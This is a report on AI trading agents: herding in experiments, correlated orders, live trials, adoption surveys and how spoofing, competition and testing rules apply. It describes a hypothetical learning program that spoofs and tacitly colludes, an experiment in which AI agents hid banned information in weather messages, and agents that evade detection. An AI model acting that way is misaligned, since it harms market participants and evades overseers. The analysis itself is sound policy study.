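The copies calculated correctly but made different predictions about what the other investors would do. In the version with default risk, which hardly changed their behaviour, their reasoning identified 20 as the number of redemptions that would make the two choices equal at θ = 0.6. Some copies predicted that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for the group, some that everyone would play safe, and some that the others were equally likely to do either. Tiny numerical differences between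 calls to the model were enough to produce these different predictions.

The copies became more predictable when each had slightly different information. In one test, θ was 0.55 and each copy saw only a private estimate of it that could be wrong by up to 0.05. All 30 reasoned that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some cutoff. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. Q-learners with similarly noisy estimates redeemed more often than theory predicts, but they no longer all redeemed together.

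Investors that run the same model can still make different decisions, at least when the decision depends on guessing what others will do. This evidence comes from three runs of one language model making a one-off choice. In a June 2025 draft that covered several language models, Anand and colleagues reported that reasoning generally made the fund less fragile but made redemptions vary more from one round to the next.

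### Language models in simulated asset markets

Economists have long studied bubbles by having people trade an asset of known value in a laboratory, where prices often rise far above that value and then crash. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) repeats this kind of experiment with language models. Prices usually stayed close to the asset's value, and most of the models forecast prices better than people had. Each single-model market contained 20 copies of the model with the same prompt, according to the survey *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025). Other markets mixed several models.

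The models also ended up with more similar portfolios than human traders do. This causes little trouble while they value the asset correctly, but if they all made the same error, few traders would be left to take the other side of their trades.

Their calm behaviour may also depend on the setting. The survey describes TwinMarket, a simulation that gives language-model investors a news system and a social network. It produced booms, busts and crashes, and rumours shifted market sentiment. Real markets would also contain other kinds of traders. Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) offers an open-source simulation for studying such mixtures. According to Anand and colleagues, its language-model agents trade against value investors, momentum traders, market makers and contrarians.

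### Copying the investors who went first

Herding can start when investors act one after another. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which financial analysts take turns deciding whether to recommend a share. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time and can see the earlier recommendations. If the first two analysts both recommend buying, the third can infer that both had good signals and puts the chance that the share is good at 84.5%. A bad private signal would lower that chance only to 70%, so the third analyst recommends buying whichever signal they receive. Every later analyst is in the same position, so their recommendations reveal nothing new.

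If two analysts were each right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, they would both be wrong only 9% of the time. If they both relied on the same AI forecast, and it was also right 70% of the time, they would both be wrong 30% of the time. Later investors who did not know that the analysts shared a forecast would follow them with too much confidence.

Prices make herding less attractive in a financial market. Early purchases push the price up, so a trader with bad news has a reason to sell. Following the crowd is profitable only if the price has moved less than the earlier orders justify.

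Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, repeated a 2009 trading experiment using language models in place of finance professionals. The models made more rational decisions than people, relying mainly on their own private information instead of market trends. Wider use of AI trading advice could therefore lead to fewer bubbles caused by investors following the crowd. However, Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd when herding was the best choice by explicitly telling them to maximise profit. That is an ordinary instruction for a trading agent, so it could bring back some of the herding.

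In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the paper, Liu doubts that the result carries over to real markets. Almost all the information available to an AI system is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal. Liu also suggests that the professionals who help train these models may have taught them not to herd. The first objection seems more serious, because even agents that ignore the crowd will trade alike if they all interpret the same news in the same way.

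Language models copied each other much more in an experiment without prices. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) repeats a well-known study in which people chose songs after seeing what others had chosen. With weak social influence, all 13 models made a song's success less predictable than people had. Success was nearly twice as unpredictable with models that did not reason before answering as with those that did, and only modestly more unpredictable with the reasoning models than with people. A song does not become more expensive when others choose it, which may explain part of the difference from the trading experiment.

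### Correlated orders without a strategy

Suppose 100 funds run the same model, and a news story leads it to recommend selling. Each fund would have sold even if no other fund used the model. The funds are not tacitly colluding, because none is giving up profit to earn a reward from the others or avoid punishment by them. If an experimenter forced one fund to buy, the others would keep selling.

Colluding speculators earn more by limiting their trades, but funds that all sell at once usually earn less because their sales push down the price they receive. Suppose the price is 100 and each sale lowers it by 0.01. A fund that sells alone receives about 99.99, but 100 funds selling together receive about 99.50 on average.

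Even a small correlation can have a large effect on total order flow. If N traders each place orders with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of their total is

σ√(N[1 + (N − 1)ρ])

With σ at 1,000 shares, this gives:

| Correlation | Total for 100 traders | Total for 10,000 traders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 14,000 | 1.0 million |
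| 0.1 | 33,000 | 3.2 million |
| 0.5 | 71,000 | 7.1 million |
| 1 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Among 10,000 traders, a correlation of 0.01 between each pair's orders makes total order flow about ten times as volatile as it would be if they traded independently. If prices move in proportion to total orders, price volatility rises by the same factor. Yet nobody comparing two traders' records would be likely to notice the correlation.

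The same arithmetic limits how much information a group of models can provide. Ten forecasters with an average correlation of ρ between their errors are worth 10/(1 + 9ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) studies a market of ten language-model agents, most of them based on a small Llama model. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports that ten forecasters trained to give answers people prefer were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.7.

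Installing several models may diversify trading less than it seems to. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026), each simulated market had 15 agents, five from each of three model families. The wording of the news changed which family traded, so the orders could be less varied than the installed models.

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency service whose agents traded with real money. Users wrote their own strategies, but all the agents ran the same Qwen model. In the largest wave of selling, the agents placed 438 sell orders for one token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. The shared model may have caused this, but agents with different models might also have sold if they had all seen the same fall in price. The agents could trade only 12 tokens, which made crowding more likely.

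### More capable models act more alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between price and value, then measured how similar the remaining trading was between each pair of models. It was more similar in pairs that scored higher on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

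The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported significance levels (p = 0.001 or less) suggest, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them. If the result holds, buying models from different suppliers would not remove the shared component. In these data, even an unlimited number of such models would reduce the variance of their average unexplained trade only from 0.021 to 0.010.

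Whether newer models herd more depends on whether herding means copying others or independently reaching the same conclusion. Models that reason seem to copy others less, while more capable models seem to reach the same conclusion more often on their own. None of these experiments compares successive versions of one model in the same market, so the effect of newer models remains uncertain.

Acting alike can also be useful, because traders who all buy an asset worth 120 when it is trading at 100 help correct its price. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more of the random traders they replaced with language models, the more closely the price followed the value. When all the traders were language models, the average error was between about 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of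 the three, had the largest error because it traded most cautiously.

The benefit disappeared when every agent read the same false commentary. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When only language models traded, the average error was five to seven times as large as when only random traders did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

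This was a severe test because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, and no trader in the market had an independent source of information. If the false comments had pushed the price of an asset worth 120 down to 90, a firm that had done its own research could have bought it for 30 less than it was worth. Better models could make such research cheaper by reading sources that nobody had time to read before, and firms would have an incentive to use sources that their rivals did not.

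That is the best reason to expect better models to stabilise prices, but it depends on firms using different information. The redemption experiment offers some evidence for this, since small differences in what the Q-learners saw kept them from all leaving at once. Switching to a better model would not by itself create such differences, and a fund has little reason to choose a worse model to keep the market stable.

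### Live trading trials

Trials in 2025 and 2026 give little sign that more capable language models reliably make higher trading profits. If they did, investors would tend to choose the same few top models. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) ran 21 language models on live prices and news for 50 days. Models that ranked highly on LMArena, a general ranking of language models, did not necessarily trade better, and the models had distinct portfolio styles. In live tests on shares and cryptocurrencies, *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that the software built around a model affected results more than the choice of model did.

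Other trials gave each agent $10,000. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a contest that began on 19 November 2025, in which agents could trade American shares every hour with simulated money. The models could explain financial concepts well but often missed important financial events. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six models bet real money on events through the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and no human could override their trades.

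The clearest comparison with a simple benchmark is *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which nine leading models wrote trading strategies for Chinese shares. The models received feedback on results from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then tested one final strategy from each on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of every share. Some models may have learned about 2024 during training, which should have made the test easier.

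A live trial of a few weeks can't separate skill from luck. Suppose an agent beats the market by an average of 5% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%. Over 50 trading days, its expected lead is about 1%, while the standard deviation from luck is about 9%. It would take 64 years for the expected lead to reach two standard deviations. Contests with many entrants also produce impressive winning results by chance. If 21 agents had no skill and their results were independent, the best would beat the market by about 17% on average over those 50 days.

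The more bets a model makes, the easier it is to tell skill from luck. A version of Grok made 424 trades in *Prediction Arena*. If these were independent bets at even odds, luck would typically move its success rate by about 2.4 percentage points, so an advantage of five points would stand out. But several bets may depend on the same event, which would leave fewer independent results than trades.

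A single run also reveals little about what the same model would do next time. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) reports that language models made drastically different trades from run to run, even with settings meant to make their answers repeatable. A $10,000 account is also too small to move most prices, so these trials can't show what would happen if thousands of investors gave their money to the same agent.

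## How widely learning agents are used in trading, and what is forecast

Most established financial firms use AI, but few let it choose and place trades. In a British survey published in October 2026, 86% of firms used AI in some form, while fewer than 10% had or planned agents to execute trades. Some people in cryptocurrency and prediction markets let language models trade with real money, but the models' share of trading in those markets is hard to measure.

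### Four uses of software in trading

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a million shares. A program with a fixed timetable could split the sale into thousands of small orders so that it moves the price less. This is algorithmic trading, which need not involve learning. A machine-learning model could predict the price over the next minute and help the program decide when to wait. A language model could summarise the company's accounts for the manager who decides whether to sell. Of these systems, only an agent would decide whether to sell and place the orders itself.

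Algorithmic trading is the oldest of the four and probably the most common. Aquilina and colleagues found that speed races, which are too fast for people to take part in, made up about 22% of trading volume in London in 2015. Algorithmic trading's total share was higher, because software also trades outside these races.

The best recent evidence on machine learning is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. A law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. That figure counts customer-service chatbots as well as models that forecast prices, and 56% of the systems reported were generative AI, which produces text and other content. The 86% is therefore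 only an upper limit on the share of these firms that use machine learning to predict prices.

No comparable percentage exists for language models in trading research. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Breeden (2026), then the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited a Financial Markets Standards Board review of practitioners' views rather than a count. Among individual investors, four in five of the less experienced aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help with investing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). That could mean anything from asking what a bond is to asking which shares to buy.

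The figure for agents that trade is the lowest. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, approve outcomes for customers or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to Ifeng's *Three concerns about AI trading, and when financial institutions will let go* (2026), a Chinese-language article that cites the Financial Times.

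### What the British survey counted

Only 105 of the 196 firms completed the full survey, which produced most of the detailed results (The Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). The shares of firms that used agents with different degrees of autonomy come from Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The last column converts these shares into approximate numbers of firms.

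| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

Firms could report more than one kind of agent. News reports have focused on the 2%, which is about two firms, but nearly half the firms had agents that could take some action. These categories do not show what the agents did. For example, a program that resets employees' passwords would also count as acting within defined restrictions, so the separate figure for executing trades is more useful here.

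Even that figure counts firms, not trades. If only one firm in 100 let agents trade, but that firm placed half of all orders, adoption would be 1% measured by firms and 50% measured by orders. AI use in this survey was concentrated, with the ten largest users accounting for 43% of the AI systems reported.

It is also unclear how firms classified learners like those in most of the experiments described so far. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, from April 2025, defines agentic AI as systems that can act autonomously to achieve specified goals. A reinforcement-learning program that trades for profit fits this definition, but a trading firm might consider it an ordinary algorithm and reserve "agent" for language models. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which gave them a reason to emphasise human control.

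Estimates of AI adoption can depend as much on which firms are surveyed as on how many actually use AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 which found that 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI. A few months earlier, a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA had put the figure at 75% among financial firms. The firms in that earlier survey were probably larger on average, and across the economy large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to have adopted AI.

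The herding discussed in the previous section can happen without autonomous agents, because firms can depend on the same models. In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and three companies accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with model suppliers. If the same model gives managers at several funds an inaccurate summary of a company's accounts, they may all sell, even though a person approves every trade.

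### The 52% figure

Many articles repeat the claim that 52% of finance firms are experimenting with agentic AI, and some attribute it to Breeden's June speech. *Agents of Change, Indeed*, a newsletter post by rationals, calls it "her own cited figure", but the figure does not appear in the speech or its notes.

The attribution of the 52% figure to Breeden seems to come from news coverage. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* credits the figure to a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research centre, but describes Breeden's comments on trading in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily assume that both came from her.

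CNA also describes the 52% as firms "already using" agents, which is probably too strong. The law firm Burges Salmon's account of the survey, *An eye on AI in financial services*, says that over half of firms were experimenting and about 21% had moved beyond pilots. If the 21% are included in the 52%, about three in five of those firms were still at the experimental or pilot stage. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's report on the survey, *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covers financial services as a whole, so the 52% does not measure the use of agents in trading.

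Another survey seems to contradict the Bank's 2%. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. This implies that about 58% of all the firms had autonomous agents. The results probably differ mainly because the surveys define "autonomy" differently. If it includes any action that a person has not approved, the Bank's closest figure is the 46% whose agents can act within restrictions.

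Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups in July and August 2026. Six (30%) used agents and another five (25%) were testing them, according to HK01's Chinese-language report *Agentic AI sweeps the financial industry*. Uses included finding data, drafting documents, writing software and some activities related to trading, though these may not have involved choosing or placing trades.

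### Prediction markets and cryptocurrency

Some of the clearest examples of language models trading with real money come from cryptocurrency and from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The previous section gave an example of each. These markets suit early adopters because cryptocurrency trades day and night, a trader can start with a small account, and someone trading their own money doesn't need approval from a risk department.

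Claims about how much of this trading comes from bots depend on how analysts identify bots. A public blockchain, the shared record on which many cryptocurrency trades appear, shows which account traded, when and how much, but not whether a person or a program made the decision. Analysts have to infer this from behaviour, for example by labelling an account a bot if it trades hundreds of times a day, trades around the clock or reacts within a second. Under such a rule, an agent that trades once a day would be counted as a person, and one operator with 50 accounts as 50 traders.

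Even if every account is correctly labeled as a bot or a person, the bots' share of a market depends on whether it is measured in accounts, trades or money. Suppose a market has 50 bots that each make 1,000 trades of $10, and 950 people who each make ten trades of $500. Bots are then 5% of accounts, make 84% of trades and account for about 10% of the money traded, and a headline could accurately report any of these figures.

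A high share of bots also doesn't show that learning agents are common. Suppose one contract pays $1 if an event happens and another pays $1 if it doesn't. If they cost 48 and 49 cents, anyone who buys both pays 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. A program can look for such gaps using a fixed rule. To identify learning, a researcher would need access to the program, or at least evidence that its behaviour changed with experience.

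### How the Bank of England's assessment changed

In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk, meaning one that threatens the financial system as a whole, from AI in financial markets. Les Commons reports in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* that Hall named herding as a possible future risk and said the Bank's task was to monitor whether adoption was growing as expected. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach".

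Under plans the Bank of England set out in April, AI adoption became a core priority for its supervisors, and a forum of officials and firms was to examine unusual cases in trading, market contagion and agents, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). An undated news summary, AllMind's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, reports that the Bank believed firms were not yet visibly using advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. The Financial Policy Committee's April warning about risks from AI investment concerned the debt that companies were taking on to build infrastructure, not AI traders.

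In her June speech, Breeden again said that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for tasks such as research, but added that this "could change quickly". She said the length of software task that leading models could complete had doubled about every seven months from 2019, and about every four months by 2024. She also doubted that people could realistically approve every action an agent took.

The summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) focused on cyber-attacks and disruption to firms' computer systems. In a speech published on 11 November, Hall returned to the subject of trading and warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to the Legal 500, he did not call for new regulations.

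Two weeks later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) stated that agents had become more sophisticated and that recent incidents had shown how hard they are to control, both individually and in groups. But the committee still considered their use in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, which simulates markets where AI agents manage portfolios.

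Over these 13 months the Bank became more worried about what agents could do, but its view of how much firms used them for important decisions hardly changed. A doubling every four months would multiply the length of task a model can complete by 64 in two years. Over a period of roughly the same length, the share of firms using AI in the Bank's surveys rose from 75% to 86%. Improvements in software tasks may not carry over to trading, and a firm's risk managers still have to approve even a model that is good at trading.

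### Forecasts that someone can check

Breeden's "could change quickly" gives no date or amount, so no outcome could prove it wrong. The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* paraphrases her as saying the use of agents "could rise rapidly", which is equally hard to test. Such warnings may still be useful, because a central bank has to prepare for harmful events that are possible but unlikely. Its warnings are therefore not estimates of what will probably happen.

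The expectations below at least have a date. The figures for British firms add those planning to adopt to those that already had.

| Who and when | Expectation | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British firms, 2024 | 85% use AI | 2027 | 86% in 2026 |
| Gartner, December 2025 | 40% of financial firms use AI agents | End of 2026 | Depends on the definition |
| British firms, 2026 | 94% deploy AI agents | Autumn 2027 | Not yet known |
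| British firms, 2026 | Fewer than 10% have agents that execute trades | Autumn 2027 | Not yet known |
| Hong Kong groups, 2026 | 95% deploy AI faster | Summer 2027 | Not yet known |

Only the fourth row is about trading. Its forecast is based on firms' own plans, which is a reasonable method for one year ahead because the firms control the decision. It does not account for new firms or for firms that might change their plans after a rival succeeds.

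*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reported that 75% of 118 firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. The forecast looks accurate, since the share reached 86% in 2026, about a year early. But the questions had changed and a different set of firms answered, so the surveys can't show how much of the rise was real. If the original 118 firms had all answered again with no new adopters, and the other 78 firms in the 2026 survey all used AI, the share would still have been 85%.

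The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of all financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. Gartner sells advice on technology, so it benefits when companies think a technology is important. With a month left, the forecast looks right if experiments count as use, because more than half of the firms in the Cambridge survey were running them. Only 21% had moved beyond pilots, so the forecast looks wrong if pilots don't count. In the British survey, 80% of firms had deployed agents, but those firms don't represent the whole industry.

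In the same article, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, predicted that early consumer applications of agents would arrive "in earnest" in early 2026. By June, Breeden was saying that consumers had mainly used agents for recommendations and still completed the purchases themselves. Rusu may have been right that the products would arrive, but "in earnest" is too vague to judge whether her prediction came true.

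### What could speed adoption up

Cheaper models make it worthwhile to use an agent for smaller trades. Suppose each decision costs 10 cents in computing and improves the result by an average of 0.01% of the amount traded. The agent is then worth using only for trades above $1,000. If the computing cost falls to 1 cent, the minimum falls to $100. Lower costs help only if the agent's advice improves the result on average.

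People also no longer need to know how to program to build trading software, because language models can write complete strategies, as they did in Qian and colleagues' test. None of those strategies beat a simple benchmark, however, so people who build trading agents this way may not profit from them.

Established firms may already have done much of the technical work needed to let agents trade. HK01 reports that 90% of the Hong Kong groups had connected AI tools to their internal systems. If a firm's research agent already reads market data and recommends trades, the firm could let it place orders by connecting one more system and changing its permissions. Few firms let agents trade now, but adoption could rise much faster than if every firm had to start from nothing, which is a good reason to take Breeden's warning seriously.

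### What could slow it down

Large models are too slow for the speed races described earlier, but this matters little to a fund that trades once a day.

A bank's own approval process can be a greater obstacle. Before a bank uses a model, its risk staff normally check how the model turns inputs into outputs. They can do this for a rule that sells when a price falls by 2%, but not for a language model with billions of parameters. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants from several firms told the Bank in late 2025 that these checks would become unsustainable as agents spread. They suggested testing what a system does and limiting its actions instead of trying to understand its inner workings.

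Most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, and they blamed some of the delay in adopting AI on their own risk departments' caution and lack of expertise. International firms also had to follow different rules in Britain, the United States and the European Union, which raised their costs and slowed adoption.

In a survey of London finance professionals reported by SecurityBrief UK, 40% named investment and trading decisions as an area where human oversight mattered most. Only risk and compliance ranked higher, at 51%. Just 1% thought oversight was unnecessary in most cases.

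Firms may also struggle to show that an agent is worth using. The Hong Kong groups listed cost and uncertain business value among their difficulties, along with poor data and a shortage of skills. In trading, a short pilot can't settle whether an agent is valuable, because luck affects the results too much. Firms can tell skill from luck sooner when an agent makes many independent trades, so they may hand over frequent, small decisions before they let an agent choose long-term investments.

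Individuals don't have to satisfy a risk department, but they may need a bank or broker to give their agent access to their account. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted automated access by outside software. The Financial Policy Committee noted that it was still unclear who would be liable, and who would compensate the customer, when an agent's transaction went wrong.

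## Market rules that depend on intent, agreement and advance testing

Market rules already apply to trading and pricing software, but several depend on what a person intended, what firms agreed, or how the software behaved in tests. A program that learns its own strategy can cause the harm these rules are meant to prevent without anyone having intended or agreed to it. Rules that depend on a trade's effects work better for such programs, though they do little about collusion or herding.

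Suppose a firm uses reinforcement learning to train a program to trade futures in Chicago and Frankfurt. The program is rewarded for profit after costs and keeps learning during use. Nobody tells it to manipulate prices or collude, but it learns two habits. Before buying, it places a large sell order, waits for the price to fall, cancels the order and buys. It also trades cautiously unless the price has just moved a long way, like the speculators in Dou and colleagues' study, and a rival firm's program has learned to do the same.

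### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

The US Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures, defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which enforces the ban, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough to violate it.

The ban has to depend on intent because cancelling orders is normal. A market maker cancels most of its quotes as prices change, but it is willing to trade at each quote until it cancels it.

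In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of using software to spoof. On one exchange, about 36% of his small orders led to trades, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer also testified that Coscia had wanted the large orders to act as decoys. The hypothetical program could leave almost identical trading records, but its programmers would have no such request to testify about, because the firm asked only for profit.

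A prosecutor might look for something like intent in the program itself. An expert could run a copy in a simulated market and compare the value it assigns to placing the large order when it can cancel and when it can't. If that value is high only when the program can cancel, the program isn't placing the order to sell. A planning algorithm might provide clearer evidence, since it works out the cancellation before placing the order. But it is unsettled whether a program's estimates could count as anyone's intent.

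If the firm's staff notice the pattern and leave the program running, a court could more easily infer that the firm intends the cancellations. This gives firms a reason not to look too closely. But a separate CFTC rule against deception covers recklessness, so ignoring obvious warnings would still be risky.

### Competition law and the need for an agreement

The main US competition statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits any "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition.

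Neither law prohibits firms from watching each other and independently deciding to compete less. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled that parallel behaviour and an unsupported claim of conspiracy are not enough to bring a case. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement, but the European Court of Justice has described it as firms knowingly replacing the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The European court lets firms adapt intelligently to what competitors do, as long as they avoid contact that would influence each other's behaviour.

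The hypothetical program's caution therefore seems legal in both the United States and Europe. The two firms had no contact, and each program adapted to prices that anyone could see. Over-pruning, in which programs learn from bad luck to avoid large orders, is even less like an agreement because the programs don't respond to each other at all.

Human traders who held back in the same way, without contact, would not have broken the law either. One justification for this leniency is that people find it hard to coordinate without talking. If software can do so more easily, the same rule will permit more harm.

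The answer might change if the programs communicated. *AI and collusion* (2026), published by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Such messages would look more like contact between firms, but a court would still have to decide whether firms that knew nothing about them had "knowingly" cooperated.

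### Testing a program before it trades

EU rules require firms to test a trading algorithm before they use it or substantially update it. The tests must ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner" and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also limit its trading at first, monitor it and be able to cancel all its orders immediately.

These rules suit a program that stays the same. Suppose the hypothetical program passes its tests and then learns to shrink its orders by 0.5% a day. No single day's change would look like a substantial update, but after 27 trading days its orders would be about an eighth smaller. That is roughly the restraint that produced the profit gain of 0.75 in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market.

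The firm could switch off learning after the test, but the result would still depend on which rivals the test simulated. Calvano and colleagues' trained programs lost most of their extra profit when paired with new rivals, then regained it as they continued to learn. A program could therefore price almost competitively in a test against unfamiliar rivals and later learn to collude.

Neural networks are also hard to test because a tiny change in their input can completely change their behaviour. Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep*, describes an image classifier that correctly identified a panda but, after the image was altered too slightly for people to notice, labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. He asks whether a tiny price change could turn a trading program's "buy" into a "strong sell". A firm can test a program under only some market conditions, and good behaviour in two similar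 conditions doesn't guarantee good behaviour in the conditions between them.

Testing one firm at a time also misses herding. In the earlier example of 100 funds running the same model, each fund's sale lowers the price by only 0.01. Every fund could pass its own test, even though their combined sales would lower the price by 1.

### Rules that depend on effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, does not always require intent. It prohibits orders that are "likely to give false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, and specifically covers algorithmic strategies that do this. A firm can defend itself by showing it had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice.

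The program's large sell orders would probably break this rule in Frankfurt, even if the same orders did not break the spoofing ban in Chicago. The likely penalty would be a fine, because criminal market-abuse offences in the EU and Britain generally depend on a person's state of mind.

The program's cautious trading is harder to challenge under rules against false signals, because its orders are meant to be filled, though they are smaller than they would be under competition. The funds that sell together also place genuine orders.

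Article 101 covers arrangements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition, but an authority must first show that there was an agreement, a concerted practice or a decision by an association of firms.

### When a firm could not have foreseen the strategy

Many lawyers and regulators would reply that firms are already responsible for what their systems do. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, of the law firm Linklaters, conclude that companies can't avoid liability under competition law simply because an algorithm made the decision. Hall argues that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for any problem the added complexity causes. The Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) wants senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems.

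This reply establishes who is responsible for an act, but not whether the act is illegal. The firm is clearly responsible for its program's sell orders, and that may be enough to breach the Market Abuse Regulation. The US spoofing ban also requires that someone intended to cancel the orders, and holding the firm responsible does not create that intent if nobody had it. The firm would also be responsible for the program's caution, but that caution is legal.

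Suppose the program learns a strategy that the firm could not have foreseen, even though it had tested for every known kind of manipulation and found none. The program makes a burst of small trades in one bond, which causes another firm's software to misprice a related option, and then buys the option. A rule based on effects could still apply if the bond trades gave a misleading signal, but a rule that required intent or recklessness could not. Prompers and colleagues expect regulators to focus partly on whether a business could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome, and the program's firm would have a good defence by that standard.

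The prospect of punishment could influence whether firms use such programs at all, even though punishing the firm may seem unfair. Suppose a learning program earns $2 million a year more than a simple one but has a 1% chance each year of doing $300 million of damage to others. If the firm had to pay for the damage, the expected cost would be $3 million a year, and it would keep the simple program. The firm would switch to the learning program if the law excused unforeseeable damage, or if regulators detected only half of such cases, because the expected cost would then be $1.5 million a year.

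The Legal 500 reports that the FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. If one firm reported a strategy that had surprised it, and the FCA shared what it learned, other firms could no longer claim that they had no way to foresee that strategy.

### Hall's proposals for trading agents

Hall's May 2024 speech describes two hypothetical trading programs built on neural networks. "Val" looks for assets whose price differs from their value, and "Flo" predicts what other traders will do.

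Hall expects programs like Val to make markets more efficient in good times. But investors would move their money to the most successful design until most programs traded alike, and a shock that the design could not handle would then hit them all at once. He compares this to 1998, when the hedge fund LTCM almost collapsed after Russia's financial crisis.

Flo worries him for a different reason. It could learn to collude, and it could also learn to profit from unstable markets by making shocks worse. On ordinary days, people might not notice that it had learned to do this.

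He proposes three kinds of safeguard:

- Firms should train programs extensively, test them in simulated markets with other learning agents, limit their losses and be able to switch them off.
- Firms should train programs to follow the regulator's rule book, much as the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow written principles. They should repeat the training in case the program forgets, and check that it is following the rules and not just avoiding getting caught.
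- Firms and regulators should keep running stress tests, designed to find conditions in which a program behaves badly or amplifies a shock.

Training on the rule book should help most with manipulation, which the rules already describe. It would help less with collusion without an agreement, because a program could follow the rules and still hold back from competing. Tests with other learning agents might reveal collusion if the simulated rivals were realistic. Neither measure does much about herding. Hall suggests stress tests of the whole financial system for that problem.

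Hall also mentions a simpler option, which he understood some firms were already using. They let a neural network search for trading signals, then put those signals into a more predictable program. A firm can test this program more thoroughly, but firms that find the same signals will still trade alike.

His second speech, given to a workshop on quantitative finance on 11 November 2026, appears in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as *Principals and Agents*. The dangers Jakubowski reports from it include collusion and amplified volatility, which herding can cause, but not manipulation as such.

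### The British competition authority's account

The CMA's March 2026 account divides algorithmic collusion into four scenarios, which it takes from the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke:

| Scenario | What happens | Position in Britain |
|---|---|---|
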